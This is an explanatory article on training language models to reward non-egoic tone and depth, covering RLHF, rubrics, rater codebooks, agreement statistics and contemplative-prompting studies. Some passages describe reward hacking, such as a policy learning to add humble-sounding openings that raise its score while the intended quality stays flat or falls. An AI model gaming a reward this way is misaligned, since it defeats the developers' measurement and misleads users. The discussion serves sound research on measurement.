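# Rewarding language models for tone and depth: how reliably people can rate such qualities, and how models game the score

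## What it means to reward a model for tone or depth

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The developers then train it further on feedback about its replies, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to a certain manner. Some of this feedback comes from checking whether a sum is right or a program runs. Tone and depth can't be checked this way, so somebody has to read the replies and judge them. The training then pushes the model towards whatever those readers rated highly.

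Suppose a user writes that she has been passed over for promotion twice and has begun to think she isn't good enough. One model replies, "I am only a humble assistant, and I feel honoured that you would share this with me. In the great tapestry of a working life, every closed door invites us to look within." Another replies, "Two rejections are weak evidence about your ability, because you don't know who you were up against. Did anyone tell you what the other candidates had? If not, you could ask before the next round opens."

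The tapestry reply sounds humble and deep, but its opening sentence is about the assistant, and the rest would fit any disappointment. The plain reply contains no humble words, and it offers the user a thought she may not have had, that she is reading a verdict on herself into a comparison when she has seen only one side of it. The difference is easy to spot when someone explains it, but raters work through many such pairs without an explanation. Can they consistently tell the two kinds of reply apart, and what happens to a model when developers train it on their ratings?

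The field has no standard definition of non-egoic tone, so here it means a manner that does not centre, promote or defend the speaker. Self-deprecation doesn't qualify, because a speaker who keeps belittling itself is still the subject of the conversation. Depth means how far a reply's ideas go beyond the obvious, regardless of its length or vocabulary, so three short sentences can be deeper than a page of philosophy. Nobody seems to have published a reward model for non-egoic tone. The evidence comes from related qualities that researchers have measured, such as self-orientation, empathy, creativity and writing quality, and applying those findings to non-egoic tone is an inference.

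### The training loop

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) outlines the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People annotate replies, and developers use the annotations to train a reward model, which takes a message and a reply and returns a number, in effect a prediction of how much people would like that reply. The language model in training, known as the policy, then writes many replies. The reward model scores them in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy from changing too much from its starting point. They can then collect annotations on the new replies, improve the reward model and repeat the process.

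Annotators either rate a reply on its own, say four out of five, or rank it against other replies to the same message. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to a chosen and a rejected reply, and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a score, and that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. For two replies *a* and *b* to the same message, with scores *r_a* and *r_b*:

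$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Here *e* is the constant 2.718…, and the fraction on the right, known as the logistic function, turns any gap in score into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. If six raters in ten prefer the plain reply to the tapestry reply, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4.

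The formula has no term for the rater's reason. Lambert points out that one number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the rating screen. The theoretical justification for using one number is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent preferences that obey certain axioms. Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, change with the framing of the question, and can even be circular.

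When a model is rewarded for tone, the policy update depends only on the score. If raters have tended to favour replies that open with a modest phrase, the reward model can learn to score that phrase highly, and the policy can then learn to include it whether or not the rest of the reply is modest. This is called reward hacking, where the measured score rises while the intended quality stays the same or falls.

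### Reward models, judges and rubrics

This kind of reward model learns its standard from human choices and stores it in millions or billions of numerical weights, so nobody can read the standard directly. An LLM judge is a general language model with a written instruction to score or compare replies. It needs no new human ratings, and anyone can read the instruction, but how it interprets a word like "deep" still depends on its earlier training.

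A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, each written as a question. A person or an LLM judge answers the questions one at a time, and the weighted answers add up to a single score. Developers can train a reward model on human answers, or they can have an LLM judge apply the rubric and supply the reward directly. In the second case, no person rates the outputs unless someone checks the judge against human raters.

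### Agreement without accuracy

In mathematics, a developer can build a preference pair automatically by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. The same method works for some instructions about form, such as Lambert's example of a request to answer entirely in lower case, which a few lines of code can check. Models find and exploit flaws in these checks, but a sceptic can redo the calculation and show that the checker was wrong. Raters' judgments of which reply has the kinder tone can't be checked this way, because those judgments are both the training signal and the standard for evaluating it.

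The case for rewarding tone and depth anyway is that judging is easier than writing. Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. That seems right for a poem about a goldfish, one of his examples, but less obviously right for depth, since a rater who doesn't know a subject may be unable to tell a new idea from a commonplace one.

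Raters can agree with one another and still be rating the wrong quality. Lambert illustrates rankings with two answers about the capital of France, one that gives only the name and another that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. His imaginary annotator prefers the longer one. Suppose a researcher shows this pair to ten raters, asks which answer has more depth, and all ten choose the longer one. Their ratings are perfectly reliable, meaning that different raters judge the same replies consistently. But the ratings are not valid, meaning that they don't measure the quality they are named after. The longer answer adds facts but no ideas, so the raters have measured length. An agreement statistic can't reveal this mistake because all ten raters made it. If raters instead disagree at random, their ratings can't measure depth or anything else.

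Developers often evaluate a reward model by how accurately it predicts human choices that were not in its training data. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A reward model that copied the ten raters perfectly would prefer the longer answer every time.

### Who wants these qualities rewarded

Training on human preferences already rewards tone to some extent, because tone affects the score. The reason to reward it separately is that general training may erode such qualities. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models that had acquired compassionate values midway through training and were then trained further on either helpfulness data or coding data. The helpfulness data eroded compassion towards animals more than the coding data did, both when the models learned by imitating example answers and when they learned from rewards. Learning from rewards eroded it more than imitation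 did, with less than a third of the data. Compassion towards animals is a value rather than a manner of speaking, so applying this result to tone is a guess, though a plausible one.

In *Toward Contemplative LLM*, Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026) built a framework for testing models on mental-health tasks. Researchers can use it to define measures such as empathy and cooperation and apply them across models. The team also hopes to test whether principles from meditation improve the models' replies.

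That hope comes from a small movement of contemplative practitioners and scientists. The newsletter post *Emptiness and Emerging AI* describes a London symposium where 30 AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners discussed whether Buddhist views of interdependence and emptiness could make AI safer. Another post, *Compassion at the Frontier*, reports on one of the Mind & Life dialogues, a series that helped found the neuroscience of meditation, and discusses whether compassion can be separated from lived experience and built into a machine as a value. These people want more than a pleasant manner, because they think a system less attached to itself and its goals would be less dangerous.

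### *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of this view. It uses four principles, mainly from Buddhism. Mindfulness is continuous monitoring of one's own goals and reasoning. Emptiness means treating every belief and objective as open to revision. Non-duality means seeing no hard border between self and other, and boundless care is concern for the suffering of all beings. Non-duality comes closest to non-egoic tone, but it concerns how a system represents itself and others rather than how it writes. A model can write fluently about the unity of all things and still make itself the centre of the reply.

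Laukkonen and colleagues propose three ways to build the principles into a model. The first is to design them into the architecture. The second is a written charter that the model uses to criticise and revise its own replies, with a classifier that could flag self-centred reasoning and other faults. The third, contemplative reinforcement learning, would reward the model's written chain of reasoning whenever it shows one of the four qualities, for instance when the model identifies and revises an overly rigid assumption. They say a main obstacle is designing rewards that authentically reflect the principles. They also worry that a model might comply with a charter superficially and miss its intent.

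Their experiments changed only the prompt, not the models' weights. In the main safety test, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests, under seven conditions: with no addition, with one of five contemplative instructions, or with an instruction that combined all four principles. GPT-4o also scored the replies, using a rubric that gave 60% of the weight to safety criteria such as harmfulness and clear refusal, and 40% to "wisdom depth", "empathetic tone" and constructive guidance.

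The mean score out of 100 rose from 59.4 with no added instruction to 74.7 with the combined instruction, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The mean was 71.6 with the boundless care instruction and 71.3 with the non-duality instruction. With the emptiness instruction alone it was 64.7, and that gain was not statistically significant.

The combined instruction ended by telling the model to be honest about uncertainty, careful about harm, and compassionate, and the judge's rubric had criteria for acknowledging uncertainty, harmfulness and empathy. The model was therefore given much of the rubric in that condition and none of it in the baseline. A fairer comparison would have used a plain request to be careful, kind and open about uncertainty. The closest condition to that was a two-step prompt that mostly asked the model to reflect on its biases,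 possible harms and the limits of its knowledge, and it produced 9.4 of the 15.3 points by itself. Depth, tone and guidance made up 40% of the weight, so a rise of 38 points on those alone would account for the whole gain in a "safety" score.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard the replies are to judge. Asked for the easiest way to impugn someone's moral character, the model with the combined instruction declined and spoke of compassion, mutual respect and "our shared humanity and interconnectedness". The reply may be wise, but it also repeats the vocabulary of the instruction to a judge whose rubric included philosophical understanding and a connection to broader human values.

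In the paper's other test, which needed no judge, a model played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The contemplative prompts raised cooperation and the players' joint score, with a reported effect of more than 7 standard deviations. Laukkonen and colleagues take the higher joint score as a sign that the model was not being naive, but the score does not show this. Under the usual payoffs, one player who cooperates and one who betrays earn more in total than two who betray each other, so the joint score can rise while the cooperative model is exploited.

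Later work has continued to use prompts. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave several models a 171-word contemplative prompt drawn from the same four principles and found medium-sized shifts on two worldview scales, Safe and Alive (0.58 and 0.63 standard deviations). The largest changes shared by several models were towards views the prompt expressed, such as the relativity of truth, so they may reflect agreement with the prompt more than a change of outlook. Sprigler and colleagues list their module for contemplative prompting as under development. There appears to be no published trial of contemplative reinforcement learning.

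## Writing a criterion that raters can apply

Any reward for tone starts with an instruction to a rater. "Rate how egoic this reply is" is too vague, because one rater will mark down every "I" and another every lecture. Psychologists had the same problem when scoring people's writing for maturity, complexity of thought and wisdom. They addressed it by writing coding manuals, which break a quality into questions and describe what earns each score, and by training raters to use them.

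### Examples need reasons

The psychologist Jane Loevinger wrote one of the most widely used manuals. People taking her test complete 36 unfinished sentences, such as "Raising a family…", and raters use the manual to assign each ending to a stage of "ego development". Ego here means the frame of reference through which someone sees the social world, not self-importance, although Loevinger thought people become less egocentric as they mature.

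Loevinger (1985), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that her first manual had a page for each unfinished sentence, with examples of answers at each of four stages. She decided it was useless for rating new answers because it didn't explain why an answer belonged at its stage. In the next version, she grouped similar answers into categories and named each category for what its answers had in common. Later she added the reasons for placing each category at its stage and cross-references to the categories at other stages that raters were most likely to confuse with it.

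A rater whose only example of an "egoic" tone is the tapestry reply might think the metaphor is what makes it egoic. Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues wrote what is probably the closest published codebook to one for non-egoic tone. It covers intellectual arrogance and intellectual humility, meaning recognition of the limits of one's own knowledge. When they gave a language model labelled examples to guide its classifications, it relied too much on particular features of those examples, so they gave it definitions alone.

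Loevinger's categories also let her check her reasoning against data, since she could see which answers tended to come from people who scored high on the rest of the test. She admitted that no data could help with an answer that appeared only once. A model in training will write many replies unlike any in the manual, and raters can judge those only by the written reasons.

### Asking about the text

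The first decision is how to divide the quality into parts. Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (*Training for Wisdom*, 2021) asked people to write about a recent social conflict and had two raters score each account on five themes: intellectual humility, awareness that situations change, acknowledgement of other people's perspectives, search for a compromise, and thought about how the conflict might be resolved. A single question such as "How wise is this?" would have left each rater to decide how much each theme counted.

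Splitting a criterion produces some parts that rarely occur. D'Alonzo and colleagues dropped labels that applied to fewer than 1% of their posts, which made the job easier for their raters. That would be risky for a reward, because a fault that is rare before training can become common if training favours it. It would be better to keep the question and look for examples of the fault.

Each part then needs a question that a rater can answer from the reply, which rules out "Is the speaker trying to look wise?" Researchers who study integrative complexity have argued over a similar question for decades. They score a passage from 1 to 7 for how far it recognises different sides of an issue (differentiation) and connects them (integration). A politician who scores high may really think that way, or may want to appear reasonable. *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri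 and Tetlock, 2003) describes attempts to settle this by comparing public statements with private papers. Two studies found the difference you would expect if leaders were trying to impress the public, and three didn't. Leaders may also write their diaries with future readers in mind.

Raters can still agree about the passage itself. They have even less evidence of intentions when a language model wrote it, so "Does the reply mention the speaker's training where it should give a reason?" is a better question than "Is the model showing off?"

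A criterion can be about the text without being about particular words. Suedfeld and his co-authors explain that "on the other hand" may alert a scorer to differentiation, but that the phrase is neither necessary nor sufficient for the score. Reasoning can also become wiser without a switch from "I" to the third person. In the first experiment by Grossmann and colleagues, one group kept a diary about themselves in the third person for four weeks, while a control group used the first person. Afterwards the third-person group reasoned more wisely about a new conflict than they had before, yet nobody in either group wrote about themselves in the third person in the accounts that the raters scored.

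### Anchors and borderline cases

An anchor describes what earns a given point on the scale. In the wise-reasoning manual, a text scores 1 if it never mentions the theme, 2 for a single undeveloped mention, 3 for several undeveloped mentions, 4 if it develops one mention in depth, and 5 if it develops two or more. Raters gave each of the scores 3 and 5 less than 1.3% of the time. In practice they used a three-point scale of absent, mentioned and developed, and three points are probably enough to start with for tone too.

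Borderline examples are more useful than typical ones, because raters need little help with obvious cases. Each example should come with its score and the reason it didn't get the next score up or down. Loevinger's cross-references similarly help raters choose between categories, and a tone manual would need them wherever one sentence could count as two different faults.

### Training the raters and revising the manual

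Integrative complexity scorers usually qualify after a workshop of up to two weeks. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) gives the standard as 85% agreement with an expert or a correlation of 0.85. In notes for learners, Eichhorn recommends practising in groups but insists that each person take the test alone. A test taken as a group would show only that the group can reach a consensus.

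D'Alonzo and colleagues trained their raters and revised their codebook at the same time. Three students labelled the first 50 of 350 Reddit posts together, then independently labelled batches of up to 100. After each batch, they measured their agreement, discussed every disagreement and rewrote definitions where necessary. The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* recommends repeating the same cycle until agreement is adequate. After the last round, the students' average kappa was 0.63, which D'Alonzo and colleagues call moderate. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students then reviewed all 350 posts and settled the labels by consensus.

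The work took at least 40 hours, or about seven minutes per post. The resulting labels are good for testing a classifier, but people who argue over posts for that long also develop an understanding that the manual doesn't record. To find out whether the written criterion works, a developer has to give it to new raters and measure their agreement on new replies.

### Trained raters and long answers

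With this kind of preparation, raters can be quite consistent. Cohn and Westenberg report in *Intelligence and Maturity* that two raters agree on about 85% of individual answers to Loevinger's test. The raters of wise reasoning reached a Kendall's W above 0.84 on every theme, where 1 means that they ranked the texts identically. These figures can't be compared directly with each other or with a kappa of 0.63, partly because percentage agreement includes agreement by chance.

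Loevinger's scoring rules exclude length, and her manual places some short answers above longer ones. For example, "takes planning", as an ending for "Raising a family…", belongs to the fifth of eight stages, while "is nice if you can afford children" belongs to the second. Even so, Cohn and Westenberg found an average correlation of 0.54 between people's stage and the number of words they wrote, across 18 independent samples and 2,721 people. They argue that complex thoughts take more words to express. In support, they cite five studies in which stage still predicted other outcomes after adjustment for word count, and a finding that mothers on a parenting programme advanced in stage without writing more.

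That is a reasonable defence of the test as a measure of people, but it is less reassuring for anyone training a reward model, because the model is trained on the scores without the rule about length. A correlation of 0.54 means word count alone could account for about 29% of the variation. For integrative complexity, the 1992 chapter reports that the number of words, sentence length and long words are related to the score but explain only a small part of it. The wise-reasoning anchors have raters count mentions, so a longer text has more chances to earn points, even if the raters don't favour length.

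### A codebook for non-egoic tone

The five questions below illustrate how to apply these lessons to non-egoic tone. Nobody has measured how well raters agree when answering them. A higher score means a more egoic reply.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply shift the focus from the user's concern to the speaker? | Every mention of the speaker helps the user | One remark about the speaker that the user could do without | The speaker is the main subject |
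| Does it display the speaker's credentials? | No, or only where the user needs to know them | Mentions knowledge or training to no purpose | Offers them in place of a reason |
| If the user has corrected the speaker, does the reply defend the speaker? (Otherwise skip.) | Admits the error, or disputes the correction with evidence | Changes the advice without admitting the error, or makes excuses | Blames the user, or denies the error without evidence |
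| Does it talk down to the user? | Respects what the user evidently knows | Explains what the user has just explained, or praises something ordinary | Treats the user as less able or sensible than other people |
| Does it claim special insight? | Gives grounds, or presents a guess as a guess | Hints at a deeper understanding | States a hidden truth as fact without grounds |

Suppose a user followed a model's advice to water a potted fig every day. He reports that the leaves have turned yellow and that his neighbour blames overwatering. Here are three possible replies:

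- Reply A: "Yellow leaves confuse most beginners. Daily watering was only ever a rough guide, and anyone who had touched the soil would have known to stop. Let the top few centimetres dry out before watering again."
- Reply B: "I was wrong. I told you to water every day, and I should have asked whether the pot drains and how wet the soil was. Your neighbour is probably right. Let the top few centimetres dry out, and check that water can escape from the bottom."
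- Reply C: "What a gift your honesty is. A mind steeped in the whole of botany still bows to a single fig. The yellow leaves are really about your fear of neglecting what you love. Water less, and listen to the roots."

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the focus | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Displays credentials | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defends the speaker | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Talks down | 2 | 0 | 1 |
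| Claims special insight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Uses of "I" | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A rater who counted first-person pronouns would rank reply B as the most egoic of the three, but it is the only one without faults. It uses "I" to tell the user which advice to discard and what the model should have asked. Reply A never mentions the model, yet it protects the model at the user's expense. Reply C boasts without a pronoun, since "a mind steeped in the whole of botany" can only mean the model's own.

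Raters would still disagree about some sentences. "Yellow leaves confuse most beginners" could be meant as reassurance, and the user might take it that way if he had just called himself a beginner. After such a disagreement, the manual's writers could add a rule that "beginner" counts against a reply only when the user hasn't called himself one. They could also include "I can't see the plant from here," which mentions the speaker but scores 0 because it helps the user judge how far to trust the diagnosis.

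The remark about touching the soil in reply A belittles the user and also shifts the blame to him, so it counts under two questions. That is defensible if the manual explicitly allows it, but the total then depends partly on how the questions overlap. The separate scores are more informative, but they are all zero for a reply that says only "That advice was wrong", because the questions measure only faults of tone, not usefulness.

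### The same exercise for depth

Rating depth takes fewer questions, but they are harder to answer. The first is whether the reply contains a relevant idea that the user hadn't mentioned and that wouldn't fit most other messages on the subject. A reply scores 0 if it has no such idea, 1 if it states one, and 2 if it also works out a reason for the idea or a consequence of it. The second is whether the reply weighs considerations against each other. It scores 0 if it only lists them or gives just one, 1 if it notes that they conflict, and 2 if it shows how to trade one against another. For both questions, raters score only the reply's best idea, so additional ideas earn nothing and a longer reply has less of an advantage.

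For example, a user might ask whether to accept a job that pays £400 more a month but adds 40 hours of travel a month. One reply runs, "This is a profound question about what we value. On the one hand, money brings security. On the other hand, time is our most precious resource. Only you can find the right balance." Another asks, "You'd be selling those hours for £10 each. Would you take an evening job at that rate?" The longer reply scores 0 for its ideas and 1 for noticing the conflict, while the shorter one scores 2 on both.

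An integrative complexity scorer could rightly credit the longer reply with differentiation, because it treats two views as legitimate. But complexity isn't the same as depth or correctness. In a 2003 chapter, Suedfeld and colleagues contrast Churchill's simple denunciation of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with Chamberlain's more complex policy of balancing deterrence with reassurance. A developer who rewards depth therefore still needs to check accuracy separately.

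Some raters don't know the subject well enough to recognize a commonplace idea. One possible remedy, still untested, is to show them several ordinary replies to the same message and have them give no credit for any idea that appears in most of those replies.

### Scores, choices and written reasons

Once the questions are written, raters can score each reply separately, choose between two replies, or choose one and explain why. Separate scores record the level of each reply, so they show when both are condescending, whereas a choice records only which is less so. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen reply in a pair is often merely better than the alternative.

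Asking raters to choose between two replies can reveal differences that their scores miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators scored pairs of replies for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then chose between them and wrote a justification. In 45.5% of pairs with equal scores, the annotators still consistently preferred one reply. Choices might reveal even more such differences for tone, since most ordinary replies would score 0 on most of the five questions above.

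Many researchers also think that comparisons are steadier than scores. Drawing on earlier work, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who built a reward model for creative writing in *UniCreative*, argue that a score such as eight out of ten is ambiguous without a fixed reference, while comparing comes more naturally to people and depends less on the difficulty of the task. This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues' data suggest that comparison alone doesn't produce agreement. Their annotators' raw preferences had a kappa of only 0.489, using a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

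The figure rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also removed pairs with no clear overall preference. This filtering gives a reward model cleaner data, but the higher figures describe only the judgments that were kept, so they aren't evidence that people compare replies consistently. Applied to tone, the same filter could remove the replies that some people find condescending and others don't.

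Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each format, using the same prompts and replies, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better. A model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0 out of 100, the best model trained from scratch on choices got 92.7, and the best model that combined both formats got 94.1. These results suggest that the format matters little for judging general helpfulness, but this may not hold for tone.

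Written reasons were less useful as training data. A model that learned to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while a similar model that learned to give only the verdict scored 90.0. Reasons are still worth collecting because a developer can read them to check whether raters are applying the criterion. If raters are asked which reply talks down to the user and they keep answering that one is "more detailed", they aren't applying it. It would make sense to collect separate scores on a small set for calibration, choices on each question for most of the data, and written reasons for a sample.

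### Who should rate

Trained specialists are the safest choice for the calibration set, but they are slow. D'Alonzo's students needed seven minutes per text. At that rate, rating the 14,236 replies in Wang and colleagues' dataset of 7,118 pairs would take more than 1,600 hours.

Most developers instead buy judgments from companies that employ annotators. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, with data arriving over six weeks. The first weeks go partly to calibration, and developers can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches. He also warns that annotators tend to favour long replies, certain kinds of formatting, and flattery, and that the beginning of a reply influences their choice too much. That last bias could lead them to favour a reply that opens with a modest phrase, whatever follows it.

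The person a reply addresses knows how it felt to read, which neither group does, so only the fig's owner can say whether "most beginners" stung. But he may also mark a reply as condescending because it told him he was wrong. Lambert lists an open question, which he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the replies, given that people like to be agreed with.

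It would be better to ask users and trained raters different questions. Users can report whether they felt talked down to, and trained raters can apply the anchors without knowing which model wrote the reply. If users keep reporting condescension in replies that trained raters score 0, even when the replies agree with the user, the anchors probably need another revision.

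## Measuring how well raters agree, and what studies have found

Before rewriting the anchors, a developer needs to know which questions raters disagree on and by how much. The usual way to measure this is to have two or more people score the same replies independently, then summarise their agreement in a number. Researchers use several such measures, and the same ratings can look excellent on one and poor on another.

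### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of replies that two raters marked the same way. Suppose two raters read 100 replies and pass each one unless it talks down to the user. Both pass 80 replies and both fail 4. They split on the other 16, with each rater failing 8 that the other passes. They agree on 84 replies, or 84%.

That sounds good until you ask how often they would have agreed by luck. Each rater passes 88 replies and fails 12. If they had scattered those marks at random, both would have passed a given reply 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both would have failed it 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12). They would have agreed on about 79% of the replies without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that the raters could have achieved above chance:

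$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} \approx 0.24$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is low because the raters mostly failed different replies. Of the 12 replies that one rater failed, the other failed only 4. Failed replies matter most to a developer who wants to stop a model from talking down to people.

Kappa depends on the sample as well as on the raters. If both raters had passed 42 replies, failed 42 and disagreed on the same 16, they would be expected to agree only 50% of the time by chance, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Faults of tone are rare in ordinary replies, so a random sample could produce a low kappa even with careful raters. It makes sense to add replies that probably have the fault, and to report how common it was in the sample.

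*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated essay scoring (AES), provides a real example. Trained student assistants marked 370 short answers in German on four economics topics. One criterion was little more than whether the student had made a serious attempt. The raters were unanimous on 93% of the answers about pilots' pay and 96% of those about a wind park, yet Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.15 for the pilots and 0.84 for the wind park. Nearly every student had tried, so each alpha depends on a handful of answers. Presumably the raters agreed on which few students to fail for the wind park answers but not for the pilots answers.

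### Scales, gaps and larger groups

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who sort replies into categories. On a five-point scale it is too strict, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. You can adapt it by writing the same formula in terms of disagreement:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

In the example this is 1 − 0.16/0.211, which again gives 0.24. Weighted kappa counts some disagreements as larger than others. The common quadratic version squares the distance between the two scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

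Krippendorff's alpha uses the same ratio but works with any number of raters, even if some didn't score every reply. Baumartz and colleagues chose it because each answer in their study had between two and four raters. Weighted kappa is mainly for pairs of raters, and Fleiss's kappa, a version for groups, needs the same number of ratings for every item. Alpha also has versions for categories, ordered scores and numerical scores.

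The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as quantities and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ordinary correlation is unaffected by constant differences in severity, so if one rater always scores two points below another, their correlation is still a perfect 1. Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count that gap as disagreement, and in whether they measure the reliability of a single rater's scores or of the whole group's average.

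| Statistic | When it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A quick check, reported beside a corrected figure | High whenever nearly all replies get the same mark |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, separate categories | Low and unstable when one category is rare |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scores | Depends on how heavily it penalises large gaps |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing ratings, most kinds of scale | Also unstable when one category is rare |
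| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores from two or more raters | The versions can give very different results |

The choice of agreement statistic can change the conclusion. Baumartz and colleagues' raters also scored each answer from 0 to 3 for coherence. On one topic, using personalised nudges to save energy, they were unanimous on only 16.5% of the answers and alpha was 0.30, but the ICC was 0.85. This kind of ICC describes the averaged score and ignores constant differences in how harshly raters score, and one of the raters often used the scales differently from the others. So 0.85 may fairly describe how well the averaged scores rank the answers, but it gives little information about how reliable a single rater's score is.

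All the corrected measures also depend on how much the rated items differ. In *CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), education researchers scored ten group discussions from 0 to 100 on seven aspects of collaboration. Two raters' scores differed by an average of 7.9 points for emotional climate and 10.9 for the handling of conflict. Yet alpha was 0.30 for climate and 0.73 for conflict. The groups had similar climates but handled conflict very differently, so the raters could disagree by more points on conflict and still tell the groups apart.

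The same study shows that pooling ratings across aspects can make agreement on each aspect look stronger than it is. Alpha was 0.64 for all seven aspects together, higher than for six of the seven separately. Raters gave climate about 76 on average and conflict about 47, and the pooled alpha counts it as agreement when raters generally score conflict lower than climate. A developer who reports a single alpha for a rubric with many questions may be measuring mostly agreement about which questions get higher scores.

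### Adding more raters

If single ratings are unreliable, a developer can average several. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. With *r* as the reliability of one rater and *k* as the number of raters, the reliability of their average is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

A single-rater reliability of 0.4 means that 40% of the variation in one person's scores is shared by all the raters and the other 60% is that person's noise. Averaging three raters leaves the shared part at 0.4 and cuts the noise from 0.6 to 0.2, so the reliability of the average is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67. Averaging six raters cuts the noise to 0.1 and raises the reliability to 0.80, with each added rater helping less than the one before.

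The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so that generous and harsh marks tend to cancel. A preference that all the raters share does not cancel. Suppose raters are asked to judge depth, but of the 40% of variation they share, 25 percentage points reflect depth and 15 reflect a liking for long replies, with length and depth unrelated. With six raters, depth accounts for 50% of the variation in the average score, length for 30% and noise for 20%. As the panel grows, the noise approaches zero and length's share approaches 37.5%. Adding raters therefore makes the average a more precise measure of depth and length combined, and a model in training can raise that score by writing more.

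### Essay readers in 1961 and the first preference labels

Researchers documented how widely readers of prose disagree long before anyone trained a language model. In 1961 Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, had 53 readers grade 300 essays by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers, who included teachers, editors, lawyers and business executives, received no shared criteria. About a third of the essays received every grade from 1 to 9, and 94% received at least seven different grades.

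Those famous figures exaggerate the disagreement a little, because 53 people are bound to produce some stray marks on any essay. The median correlation between pairs of readers, 0.31, is more informative. By the Spearman–Brown formula, nine such readers would be needed for their average mark to reach a reliability of 0.80.

The disagreement had a pattern, which is the more useful finding for anyone writing a rubric. A statistical analysis of which readers agreed with each other found five groups, each rewarding a different quality: ideas, organisation, correct grammar and spelling, choice of words, or personal flavour. Averaging all 53 readers' scores would have given a stable result, but its meaning would have depended on how many readers from each group were on the panel.

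The people who labelled the first large preference datasets for language models had to answer a similarly open question about which reply was better. In 2020, OpenAI researchers training a model to summarise Reddit posts reported that their labellers agreed with them on about 77% of pairs, and that the researchers agreed with one another on about 73%. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At Anthropic that same year, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

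With two replies in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.46 and 63% to roughly 0.26. These figures are for general quality, where a factual error or a missed instruction sometimes decides which reply is better. Raters judging only tone or depth have fewer such errors to go on, which could lower agreement, but they also have fewer qualities to weigh against each other, which could raise it.

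### Agreement on empathy and self-orientation

The closest thing to a measurement of agreement on non-egoic tone is one question in a study of empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and language models as raters of 200 text conversations in which one party described a personal difficulty and a human offered support.

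The conversations came in equal numbers from four datasets, each with its own set of questions:

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on empathy, relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME, which uses posts and replies from mental-health forums on Reddit, has three, on warmth, exploring the other person's feelings and showing an understanding of them.
- Perceived Empathy has nine, most of them about how a reply would make the other person feel, such as understood, validated or seen.
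- Lend an Ear, which the team introduced, has six questions about what the supporter did in a chat about a problem at work.

Three communication experts, all of whom co-wrote the paper, answered all 21 questions independently. They had a brief overview of the questions but no joint training, so Kumar and colleagues regard their agreement as a lower bound on what trained coders could reach. But one of the three had trained with another, and their team had written the Lend an Ear questions. Both facts probably raised the experts' agreement.

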